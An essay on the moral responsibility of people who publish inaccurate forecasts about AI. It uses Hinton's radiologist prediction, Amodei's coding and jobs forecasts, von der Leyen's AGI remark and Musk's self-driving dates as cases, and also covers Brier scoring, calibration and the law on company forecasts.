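# Moral responsibility for inaccurate public forecasts about AI

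## What a public AI forecast is and how one can be responsible for it

A public forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) is a publicly available statement about what AI will be able to do, when it will be able to do it, or how much harm it will cause. Researchers, company heads, commentators and politicians publish such forecasts, and investors, governments, students and workers make plans with them in mind. This raises the moral questions of what forecasters owe to people who rely on their forecasts, and when a wrong forecast gives those people a reason to blame the forecaster.

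Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, made a forecast of this kind on 20 May 2025, in a speech to the EU's annual budget conference. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said, according to the text in *President of European Commission expects human level AI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. She concluded that the next budget would have to respond fast. The officials who would draft that budget had the most reason to listen, but an investor could take the forecast as a hint of public money for data centres, and a student choosing between translation and nursing could take it as career advice. The EU had also relied on the earlier forecast when it negotiated its current budget.

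In November 2025 more than 70 AI scientists asked the EU Commission President to withdraw the statement, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. Two of the critics, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), put the number of signatories at over 200 in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* and argued that the expectation behind the statement had already entered the Commission's plans for AI. The letter, reprinted in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), calls the statement "unscientific and inaccurate" and traces it to three company heads: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The Commission took about three months to answer a request for documents from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle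 Big Tech* (2025), its answer also named the scientific literature and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, as grounds for the statement.

One reader on LessWrong thought the fuss over von der Leyen's remark was misplaced because she was only reporting that expert opinion had moved towards earlier dates, not really trying to predict anything. That may be right, but her listeners still heard a year they could plan around.

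### The forms a forecast takes

The simplest public AI forecast gives a date by which AI will reach a stated ability, which people in the field call a timeline. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an online record of predictions, lists several that fell due in 2025. One was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That standard is set in points, and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think met it with 35 out of 42. Another, from Elon Musk, was that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The Ledger reasonably counts this as a miss, but somebody had to decide what "smarter" meant because Musk's forecast had no resolution criterion, a test fixed in advance that decides whether a forecast came true.

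A missing definition matters most in forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In October 2026, Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital published nine predictions in his annual *State of AI Report*, the last of which was "AGI 2027". *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out that he didn't define AGI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of specialists and practised forecasters who answer the same questions over several years, defined it as AI that outdoes top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost. The panel's middle estimate was 2050. OpenAI had already announced that its new model GPT-6 Astra marked the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). If we generously accept OpenAI's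 claim as the test, Benaich's forecast came true about five weeks before he published it, but under LEAP's definition it is very unlikely to come true.

The definition a forecast uses can change its date by more than new evidence does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey in which AI researchers gave 2047 as the middle date for machines that outperform humans at every task. Their middle date for the full automation of labour, which sounds similar, was 69 years later, in 2116. Rewording a question while keeping the same definition shifted answers by another ten to fifteen years.

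Some forecasters give a range instead. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in two to three years, down from three to five, as Hunt (2026) reported in October in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*. He also defined AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and offered a test for recognising it, according to Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. That is more than most people in his position provide. Readers still need to know how likely he thinks it is that AGI will arrive within his range, because otherwise they can't tell how surprised he would be if it arrived in 2032.

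A probability supplies that missing part. When the event is a harm, such as a catastrophe that AI causes, the published probability is a risk estimate. Many authors use words instead of a number. Altman told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be "very surprised" if 2030 came without "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" (Fortune, 2025). One listener might take this to mean an 80% chance of such models by 2030, and another a 99% chance. The ability he describes is also vague, since a chess program already does things that no human can.

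A scenario is a story in which one event leads to the next. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. If a scenario has ten steps, and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has only about a 35% chance of coming true (0.9¹⁰). An author who expects to be right about nearly every step should therefore still expect the story as a whole to be wrong.

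Other forecasts are conditional, such as a forecast that AI will reach some ability by 2030 if investment continues. Sarma and colleagues state that their analysis largely assumes present trends in investment and scale will persist, and they list what could break those trends, including a technical plateau, tighter credit and a public backlash. If the condition fails, the forecast is neither right nor wrong. This is a fair defence if the author stated the condition at the start, but much less fair if the author added it afterwards.

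The last kind of forecast is the flat denial, "AI will never do this". One counterexample refutes it, but waiting can never confirm it. The forecast "AI will do this some day" has the opposite defect, since one example confirms it but waiting can never refute it. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid AI progress in mathematics, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) recounts this exchange in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics.

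### Median, mode and the scoring of probabilities

A forecaster who gives a single year has usually boiled down a whole spread of beliefs, and there is more than one way to do the boiling. Take an invented forecaster who divides her confidence about the arrival of AGI like this:

| Year of arrival | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
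| 2028 | 18% | 38% |
| 2029 | 12% | 50% |
| Later, or never | 50%, thinly spread | |

The mode is the single most likely date. Here it is 2027, as long as no later year gets as much as 20%. The median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, and here it is the end of 2029. She can truthfully say "2027 is the most likely year" while she thinks it 80% likely that 2027 will pass without AGI. A reader who hears "probably by 2027" has misunderstood her badly, though she said nothing false. (An ordinary average is no help, because part of the last row belongs to "never", which has no date to average.)

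Probabilities also need their own kind of marking. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, those to which she gives 20% about 20% of the time, and so on along the scale. The Brier score puts a number on the size of the errors. For each forecast, take the stated probability $p$, subtract the outcome $o$ (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the gap, and average over all $N$ forecasts:

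$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose Anna gives an event a 90% probability, Ben gives it 30%, and it doesn't happen. Anna scores 0.81 and Ben 0.09. If it had happened, Anna would have scored 0.01 and Ben 0.49. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Ben looks far better, but the failure does not prove Anna wrong, because events with a true chance of 90% fail to happen one time in ten. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. The failure is still evidence for Ben's forecast, since it was seven times as likely if his number was right (70%) as if Anna's was (10%). Anyone who began undecided between them should now clearly favour Ben, but someone who began with twenty-to-one confidence in Anna's methods should still favour her by about three to one.

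It gets easier to judge a forecaster's calibration as more outcomes come in, but only slowly. If Anna makes ten independent forecasts at 90%, she has about a 7% chance of missing three or more even if she is perfectly calibrated. AI forecasts are also rarely independent, and several misses with one cause are closer to a single mistake than to several. Todd explains that several of his own forecasts were too slow for the same reason. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often placed his numbers halfway between the faster trend and the slower one.

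The Brier score has a further property, and it bears on honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is $q$ but announces $p$. The score she should expect is

$$q(p-1)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

She controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when $p=q$. She therefore expects the best score if she publishes what she believes. If she believes 30% and publishes 90%, she expects a score of 0.57, compared with 0.21 if she had published 30%. This incentive works only if someone scores her forecasts, and scores many of them.

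Sarma and colleagues note that no AGI forecasts have been resolved yet, and that a good record on short-term, exact questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. They also cite a study of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala could not tell experts' forecasts from those of non-experts, or from past forecasts that had failed. Anyone who wants to judge an AGI forecaster today has to look at something other than whether the forecast came true.

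### Four faults

The letter to von der Leyen conflates separate complaints. A forecast can be false, it can rest on poor grounds, its author may not believe it, or its author may word it so that people will take it to mean something else. Any of these can happen without the others.

The main fault of one of Todd's forecasts was that it was false. In August 2025 he joined LEAP and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast was too slow, meaning that it predicted less progress than occurred (a too-fast forecast predicts more). He meant the number, the question was exact, and his figure was higher than most of the panel's. He had split the difference between two trends, which was defensible at the time. He does admit that he hadn't fully taken in that,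 on a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as a rise from 10% to 20%. So even this forecast had a fault besides being false, as most real false forecasts do.

An invented case makes it easier to consider poor grounds on their own. Imagine a columnist who wrote in 2024 that AI would win gold at the Olympiad in 2025, and who believed it because 2025 is a perfect square. She was right, sincere and clear, but nobody should have relied on her. Poor grounds are also the main complaint in the scientists' letter, where they object that the Commission took marketing for evidence. AI progress in 2026 fit von der Leyen's forecast fairly well, and much better than her critics seem to have expected, but that does not answer the objection. Evidence that the Commission had relied mainly on Bengio and the literature would.

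A chief executive could privately expect AGI in 2035 but tell investors 2028. If the evidence in his own laboratory favoured 2028, though he distrusted it, and AGI arrived that year, his forecast would have been true, well founded and clear, but he would still have deceived his investors about what he thought. Insincerity is hard to prove from outside. The letter attributes the company heads' statements to "profit-motive and ideology", but an ideologue believes what he says, while a person who stands to gain may or may not believe it. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check the evidence, but nothing more. Hype, in the sense of claims that go beyond the evidence and serve to attract attention, money or support, can be sincere.

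A forecast's wording can mislead even when nothing else is wrong with it. Suppose the forecaster with the table publishes under the headline "AGI in 2027" and explains in a note that this is her most likely year. Her reasoning is sound, she believes every word, and AGI does arrive in 2027. She has still led thousands of readers to think that she considered AGI in 2027 probable, when she gave it one chance in five. Todd points out that *AI 2027* likewise gave a mode and not a median.

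### Causing harm, being to blame and having to answer

Suppose the student gives up translation because of von der Leyen's sentence, and translators turn out to be in great demand. He would have stayed if she had never said it, so the forecast is a cause of his loss. He also relied on the forecast, meaning that he acted on it in a way its author could have expected. This does not settle whether she did wrong. Blame here means the judgement that a person did wrong and has no adequate excuse. A careful forecaster who says 80% and explains why may cause a great deal of harm when the forecast turns out wrong, yet deserve no blame. A forecaster can also be to blame without causing harm, for example by telling a lie that nobody believes.

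A forecast can also affect events through a chain of people. Three company heads made a forecast, the Commission took it up, and von der Leyen presented it to a budget conference as something "we expect". By saying "we", she became an author of the forecast as well as a messenger. The company heads may have expected newspapers to repeat them, but perhaps not a budget to follow. How much each contributed to the result is a separate question from how much each is to blame.

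Forecasters sometimes help cause the events they forecast. A forecast is self-affecting if publishing it changes the chance that it comes true. Sarma and colleagues recount that Gordon Moore thought Moore's Law, his observation about the steady improvement of computer chips, had become self-affecting because every chip maker knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace.

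Accountability means having to explain, correct or bear consequences for what one said, whether or not one is to blame. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025), a paper on the claims that machine learning researchers make about society, draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens to describe what this requires. Somebody can question the person who made the claim, somebody passes judgement, and the person addresses the harm and faces consequences. The paper argues that researchers gain authority and funding from speculative claims while the people affected have no means to contest them. There was a little more accountability in the von der Leyen affair, where the Irish Council asked a question and slowly got an answer, and the scientists passed judgement. Todd went further voluntarily by publishing his forecasts beside the results and explaining which had missed and why. He was accountable for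 them in the full sense, though it would be odd to blame him.

An author's responsibility also raises different questions before and after the outcome is known. Before publication she does not know the outcome, so she cannot have a duty to be right. Her duties concern what she controls: her grounds for the forecast, her candour, her wording, how the forecast can be tested, and whether she has considered who will rely on it and how an error in either direction would harm them. Philosophers of science discuss this last duty as inductive risk. Once the outcome is known, a fair judge asks what she knew and what she should have found out, since ignorance can itself be culpable, rather than inferring from the outcome whether she decided well. The judge must then decide whether the outcome should count at all, which is the problem of moral luck.

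Publishing a forecast also creates duties. People rely on it, so a forecaster who changes her mind owes it to them to say so, as Hassabis did when he publicly revised his dates. If she stays silent, she can deserve blame a year later even if she was blameless when she published.

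## Predictions that jobs would disappear, 2016 to 2026

Some forecasts about jobs have passed their predicted dates and can now be checked, unlike forecasts about AGI. The best known is from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Researchers in several countries have since asked medical students whether AI discouraged them from choosing radiology, and these surveys are the best evidence on whether anyone relies on such forecasts. Dario Amodei's two 2025 forecasts, one about programming and one about office jobs, are harder to check.

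### Hinton's forecast and what happened to radiologists

Hinton said "People should stop training radiologists now" while on stage in Toronto with two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio. He expected that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" and called this "completely obvious". Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples. The economist Joshua Gans, in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that he found the argument compelling. A radiology resident writing in The New Republic in 2024 quotes Hinton more fully, including a hedge that many retellings omit: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

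Gans separates the prediction in this statement from the advice. Hinton was an expert on whether machines would learn to read scans. But the advice to stop training people was sound only if reading scans was most of the job, hospitals let machines do it, and cheaper reading did not lead doctors to order many more scans. Hinton had no special knowledge of these conditions.

American hospitals kept hiring radiologists despite the advice. AI Forecast Ledger cites a count showing that the number of US radiologists rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, quotes an economist, Christoph Herpfer, who puts the growth at about 10% over the last ten years. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the radiology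 staff at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota grew by 55% between 2016 and 2025, reaching 400. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, puts average pay at $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. A later survey cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez puts it at $571,000.

Training places also grew, from 1,129 in diagnostic radiology in 2022 to 1,239 in 2026, according to the US residency match results tabulated by AuntMinnie (2026). If programmes had followed Hinton's advice for only five years, at a thousand places a year, the country would have had about 5,000 fewer radiologists, equal to one in seven of those it had in 2023. If he had been right and everybody had ignored him, thousands of young doctors would have spent a decade preparing for a job that was about to disappear. Both mistakes would have done serious harm, and his advice addressed only the second.

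The Ledger marks the forecast as missed. Its test is whether demand for radiologists, or their number, had fallen by about 2021. Hinton's sentence was about who would read scans better, and that prediction was much more accurate. CheXNet, a model from 2017, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, as Mousa reports, and several companies have since built models that beat radiologists in benchmark tests for hundreds of diseases. But Hinton's advice makes no sense unless the jobs disappear too, so the Ledger's test seems fair to the statement as a whole. Its lead figure is an odd choice, though, because it is itself a forecast that the supply of radiologists will grow by 25.7% between 2023 and 2055.

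### Hinton's own account of the mistake

By 2023 Hinton had moved the date when he expected deep learning to match radiologists another 10 or 15 years away, according to The New Republic. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that he told the New York Times in 2025 that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and had been wrong about the speed. He explained the forecast most fully in a June 2026 interview with the podcast Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, where he called it "a bad prediction" and gave two reasons.

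One reason Hinton's forecast about radiologists was wrong is that demand for health care is elastic, so doctors order more scans when scans become cheaper to read. The other is that he didn't know what radiologists do. He was generalizing from one unusual person, a former student with a medical degree who didn't much like people and had taken a job that consisted only of interpreting scans. Hinton admits that "he was my model for radiologist". The forecast was sincere and clear, but the grounds for his advice were poor.

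Hinton could have found out what radiologists do by asking. Soon after his statement, *Prediction Machines*, by Gans and his co-authors, examined radiologists' work and listed five tasks that would still need people in the short and medium term, including choosing which image to take and overriding the machine when a doctor has information it lacks. The book did not predict that radiologists would be safe, since other specialists might take over those tasks. It concluded only, from evidence available to anyone, that Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists didn't follow from his prediction.

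Hinton also said in the 2026 interview that he had not thought of the remark as a public statement, since "it was just a lecture at a hospital". He may well have said it at a hospital too, but Gans links to a video of him saying it on stage, and Hinton repeated it to a journalist in 2017. Mukherjee (2017), in *AI versus MD*, quotes him saying that radiologists were like the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. "I said this at a hospital," Hinton added. "It did not go down too well." Someone can fairly complain when an offhand remark to colleagues follows him for a decade, but less so if he also repeated it to a magazine writer.

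He now thinks he was "way early", but he still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones and otherwise discussing treatment with patients. He said he didn't know whether there would be more or fewer radiologists. He then forecast that AI would replace everyone in call centres, because demand for complaints about bills is not elastic. The interviewer objected that companies using AI for simple queries report longer and more valuable conversations on the rest. The same kind of objection proved right about the radiologist forecast.

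### Whether students listened

*Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian Medical Students' Preference for Radiology Specialty* (Gong, Nugent and colleagues, 2019) reports an anonymous online survey sent to students at all 17 Canadian medical schools in March 2018, which received 322 replies. Seventy respondents ranked radiology first, and 48.6% of them said AI made them anxious about the choice. The survey also asked all respondents how they would rank the specialties if AI were not a consideration, and 84 put radiology first, according to Ridley's *Are medical students avoiding radiology because of AI?*. So AI had deterred one in six of the students who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice. Of the 133 respondents who had radiology among their top three choices, 67.7% expected AI to reduce demand for radiologists and 29.3% expected it to replace them outright.

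An American survey had almost the same result. Ridley reports in *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology* that Kristin Reeder and Hwan Lee surveyed 463 students at 32 medical schools between February and April 2020. Without the influence of AI, 21.4% of the students would have ranked radiology first, but only 17.7% did so with it, a relative drop of 17%.

The agreement is striking, but one in six is only 14 students in the Canadian survey and about 17 in the American one. The Canadian replies average 19 per school, and students who worry about AI are probably more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. For the key answer, students also had to guess what they would have wanted in a world without AI. Other surveys give mixed results. Ridley reports in *Are U.S. medical students avoiding radiology due to AI?* that nearly half of more than 150 American students in radiology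 interest groups said AI had made them less enthusiastic. In *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a survey of 281 students, 57% would not change their choice of specialty because of AI, 10% would, and 34% said perhaps.

The fear has also lasted. RT Medical, a company that writes about the field, describes a recent survey of 401 Canadian students and residents. Among those interested in radiology, a third said AI discouraged them and 13% said it encouraged them. Those who believed AI would reduce demand for radiologists were half as likely to be interested in the specialty.

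These surveys measure the effect of fear of AI, and Hinton was only one source of it. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, told *The Economist* that AI would replace radiologists sooner than their executive assistants, according to the French paper *Interventional radiology and artificial intelligence in radiology*. The paper blames such statements for radiology's fall from the most attractive specialty in France in 2012 to seventh place in 2017. Hinton spoke in 2016, so much of that fall may have come before his prediction. The evidence that his own words influenced particular people is anecdotal. The resident in *The New Republic*, who was in college in 2016, calls them "consequential" and knows "at least a few people" who chose other careers because of these predictions.

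Application numbers give less cause for alarm than the surveys do. *Diversity in radiology* reports an average of just under 2,400 applicants a year to American diagnostic radiology programmes from 2017 to 2021, with a low of 2,274 in 2019 and a peak of 2,577 in 2021. In 2022 the programmes filled 1,128 of their 1,129 places. The number of places, rather than the number of willing students, seems to have limited how many radiologists the country trained, with other applicants taking the places of students who were frightened away.

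Hinton's forecast probably did little to cause the American shortage of radiologists in those years, although people often blame it. If it harmed anyone, it harmed the students who wanted to go into radiology but turned away from it, since the specialty went on to pay over half a million dollars a year. Some of them will be happy in other specialties, such as cardiology. Others may be glad in 2045 that they listened, because a career lasts thirty years or more and Hinton still expects AI to take over reading scans.

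The margin has narrowed since then. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports more places than ever across diagnostic and interventional radiology (1,478, up 5%) and fewer applicants. Programmes still filled 98% of the diagnostic places, but if applications keep falling, places will start to go unfilled because students have been deterred.

### What AI can do and how fast people use it

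Job forecasts usually treat what AI can do and how quickly the economy will adopt it as a single question. In radiology, Hinton was roughly right about what AI could do but wrong about how quickly hospitals would adopt it.

One reason for the gap is that benchmark results overstate how well a model will perform in a hospital. Mousa reports that a tool's performance can drop by up to 20 percentage points on data from another hospital. Of the models in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one site. Most models also detect only one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a day's work.

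Regulators and insurers also favor keeping a doctor involved. The US Food and Drug Administration requires far more evidence for software that works without a doctor than for software that assists one. Medicare and Medicaid, the big public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Malpractice insurers are wary because one faulty program can harm thousands of patients, and some contracts exclude diagnoses that software makes alone.

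The job also contains more than reading, and demand for scans is not fixed. These two effects can be put into one formula. Let $s$ be the share of a radiologist's time that goes on reading scans, let AI make reading $k$ times faster, and let the number of scans grow by a factor $D$. If the other work grows in step with the scans, the number of radiologists needed changes by the factor

$$R = D\left(1 - s + \frac{s}{k}\right)$$

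A study of three hospitals in 2012, which Mousa cites, found that reading took 36% of radiologists' time. If AI halved reading time, each scan would take 82% as much of a radiologist's time as before, so hospitals would need 18% fewer radiologists if the number of scans stayed the same. But caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and 1.25 × 0.82 is about 1.03, so hospitals would need slightly more radiologists. Even if AI did all the reading, 56% more scans would be enough to keep every radiologist busy. Imaging has grown that much before. After hospitals replaced film with digital images, imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

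Hinton's former student, who did nothing but read scans, has $s = 1$. For him the formula gives $R = D/k$, which falls towards zero as the machines improve, for any plausible growth in demand. Hinton's forecast followed from the assumption that radiologists only read scans. A reader of Mousa's article commented that many radiologists now work remotely and read images all day, with little contact with patients or other doctors. These radiologists are closer to Hinton's student than to the 2012 average. If reading takes 90% of their time and AI halves the time needed to read each scan, 25% more scans would still leave work for only about 69 radiologists in every 100.

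So far, AI tools mostly assist radiologists. By early 2026 the FDA had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*. Some tools draft reports, and others move urgent images to the top of the list. A 2024 investigation estimated that 48% of radiologists used AI at all. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* reported in May 2026 that the tools were not yet arriving fast enough to relieve heavy workloads.

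Anyone predicting the effect on other jobs should check which of these obstacles those jobs share. Programming has very few of them. The law doesn't require a licensed person to approve most code, and a programmer can adopt a new tool in an afternoon.

### Amodei on who writes the code

In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. The deadline for the 90% forecast therefore fell between June and September 2025. AI Forecast Ledger marks it as missed.

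In October 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that its own model, Claude, had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. On one reading, then, Amodei was right about the share and about a year late. The filing gives only September's share, so Claude may have passed 90% some months earlier. His error was small compared with that of anyone who thought in 2025 that this was decades away. But he had forecast three to six months and it took up to eighteen, a difference that would have mattered to an employer who stopped hiring junior programmers because of the forecast.

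On the other reading he was wrong, and may still be, because he said "the code", which a listener would take to mean everyone's code, not just Anthropic's. Anthropic makes the model, its engineers know especially well how to use it, and it has strong reasons to use it heavily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI writes 90% of the code at companies like Anthropic, which produce a tenth of the world's new code, and 40% of the code everywhere else. AI would then write 45% of all new code. A resolution criterion would have specified whose code counts, and whether AI counts as having written code when a person directs the model and reviews the result.

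The phrase "90% of code" can also mislead someone who is choosing a career, even when it is true. If a team's engineers still write their usual 1,000 lines a week and AI adds another 9,000, AI writes 90% of the code, but the engineers have no less to do. The share would be the same if AI wrote 900 of the original 1,000 lines, which might leave the engineers much less to do. A student can't tell from the figure alone which of these is happening. Gans's distinction between forecasts about tasks and advice about jobs applies here as well.

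Amodei's company sells the tool he was talking about, which creates a conflict of interest. That conflict, like the law on what companies may tell investors, is better discussed with the case of Tesla. It doesn't show that he was insincere. The later figures suggest that he was describing a real trend but overestimated its speed.

### Half of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Amodei has more recently argued that AI may transform and expand some kinds of work rather than simply replace them.

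The window runs to May 2030, so the forecast has not failed. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, far from 10%, though payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, as HRD America reported in December. The general rate is a poor test of the first half of the forecast, because entry-level office workers could fare badly without moving it much. Neither half of the forecast implies the other. To raise unemployment from 4% to 10% by itself, the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs would have to put 6% of the workforce out of work. Entry-level office jobs would have to make up at least 12% of all jobs for that to happen, even if nobody who lost one found other work.

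The "could" in Amodei's warning gives no probability, and "entry-level" needs a definition before anyone can check whether half of those jobs have disappeared. Counting layoffs would not be enough, since an employer can also close an entry-level job by not hiring the next graduate. Even a clear outcome in 2030 might be hard to interpret. The warning is a self-affecting forecast if governments or companies act on it, so unemployment of 6% in 2030 could mean that he was wrong or that their response prevented a larger rise.

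In May 2026, Sam Altman told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference by video that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology when it launched ChatGPT in 2022 but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026). He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by 2026, and said he was "delighted to be wrong". He now thinks people value human contact more than he had assumed, and gave the example of letting an AI answer his messages under its own name, then going back to answering some of them himself. This anecdote is rather weak evidence about the labour market. The same report names HSBC, Amazon, Standard Chartered and Commonwealth Bank among the companies that have said AI is replacing some of their jobs.

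In August Altman put more weight on how slowly the economy changes. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, he had expected the software business to be "up for grabs right away". He said in a podcast that he was wrong about the speed because "the economy just has so much inertia", as Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* reports. People keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way.

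Altman and Hinton each say they were right about the technology and wrong about how the world would take it up. These admissions are useful, and more than many forecasters offer, but they are a weaker defence than they may seem. Both men were wrong about jobs, which matter more to listeners choosing a career than which diseases a model can detect. A forecaster who knows only the technology can say so and leave predictions about jobs to people who have studied how hospitals and offices work. Inertia can also delay a predicted outcome without preventing it. Altman himself said the risk of mass job losses "still may" materialise.

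### Frightening people and preparing them

Some radiologists think the forecasts do harm. Tonie Reincke, an interventional radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that talk of AI replacing radiologists may discourage medical students and worsen the shortage, even if the fear has little basis. In August, Altman complained that AI's builders had made it "really scary", citing a prediction that half of all jobs would vanish in the next year. That exaggerates Amodei's prediction, which was that half of entry-level office jobs would vanish in one to five years. Retelling distorts forecasts, as it did when people dropped Hinton's "ten years", and a forecaster can foresee this.

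The reply is that silence would also harm people. When critics told Altman that he could have spared the world a lot of gloom, he answered that he had seen "a real risk" and thought it worth talking about. A forecaster who really believes that half the entry-level jobs in an industry may vanish by 2030 would wrong the students now borrowing money to train for those jobs if she kept quiet to avoid upsetting them. This argument supports Amodei's decision to give his warning, whether or not it comes true.

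Jones (2026) wrote *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* with Patrick O'Donnell. Both run training programmes in the San Francisco Bay Area, so they have a stake in the question. They think Hinton's error should make people humble about naming the jobs AI will erase, but they also suspect that AI is closing the way into some occupations by taking over the routine work on which beginners learn. The resident in The New Republic has the same worry about radiology, because easy scans are easy only for someone who has read thousands of them. The local shortage that Jones and O'Donnell describe is of about 600 technologists, who take the images, not of the doctors Hinton had in mind. They propose starting training earlier, with paid work experience for high-school students and an 18-month course that is almost free for trainees and costs the hospital $15,000 each.

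The student surveys give some guidance on how to warn people without scaring them off. In Gong's survey, students who were confident that they understood AI were less anxious about radiology. British students who had received teaching about AI were more likely to consider the specialty, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. team analyzes medical students' views on AI, radiology*. Neither finding proves that teaching removes fear, since keen students may seek out the teaching. In Reeder and Lee's survey, students who had heard about AI from radiologists and residents were more likely to rank the specialty lower, so the effect of hearing from informed people seems to depend on what they say.

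The Canadian students wanted expert opinion on AI more than anything else. Hinton could have told them in 2016 that a machine would probably read many kinds of scan as well as they could within ten years, that he didn't know how much of a radiologist's day was spent reading scans, and that they should ask a radiologist. They would have had the warning and a way to check it, and the part he was expert in would have held up fairly well.

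## Tesla's self-driving promises and the law on company forecasts

Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, makes forecasts about a product his company sells, whereas Geoffrey Hinton had nothing to sell to the students who took his forecast seriously. Since 2016 Tesla has charged customers for an option called Full Self-Driving (FSD), while Musk has kept giving dates by which its cars would drive themselves. Customers and investors have sued, so American courts have had to decide when a company's wrong forecast breaks the law.

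### Ten years of dates

This table gives a selection of Musk's forecasts. He made many others like them.

| Date of forecast | What Musk forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla will drive from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | End of 2017 | Missed |
| February 2019 | Door-to-door driving with no intervention; he was "certain" | End of 2019 | Missed |
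| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road, "for sure" | 2020 | Missed |
| January 2021 | Cars that drive more reliably than a human; "highly confident" | End of 2021 | Missed |
| April 2022 | Software and cameras that match or exceed human drivers | End of 2022 | Missed |
| May 2023 | Full autonomy | End of 2023 | Missed |
| January 2025 | A paid driverless service in Austin, Texas | June 2025 | Opened on time, with a safety monitor in each car |
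| April 2025 | Owners can sleep in the car and wake up at their destination, in many US cities | End of 2025 | Missed |
| January 2026 | Fully autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the United States | End of 2026 | Not yet due |

If each of the seven missed forecasts had been 70% likely and independent, the chance of missing them all would have been about 1 in 4,600 (0.3⁷). They weren't independent, because one mistaken assumption about how fast the cars would improve could make them all wrong. That would be a good excuse if Musk had made all seven on the same day, but he made most of them after earlier ones had failed. In 2023 he said that he had been wrong before and might be wrong again, and in 2024 that he tended to be "a little optimistic" about time frames. Since he knew his forecasts tended to be too early, he could have added a few years to them before announcing them.

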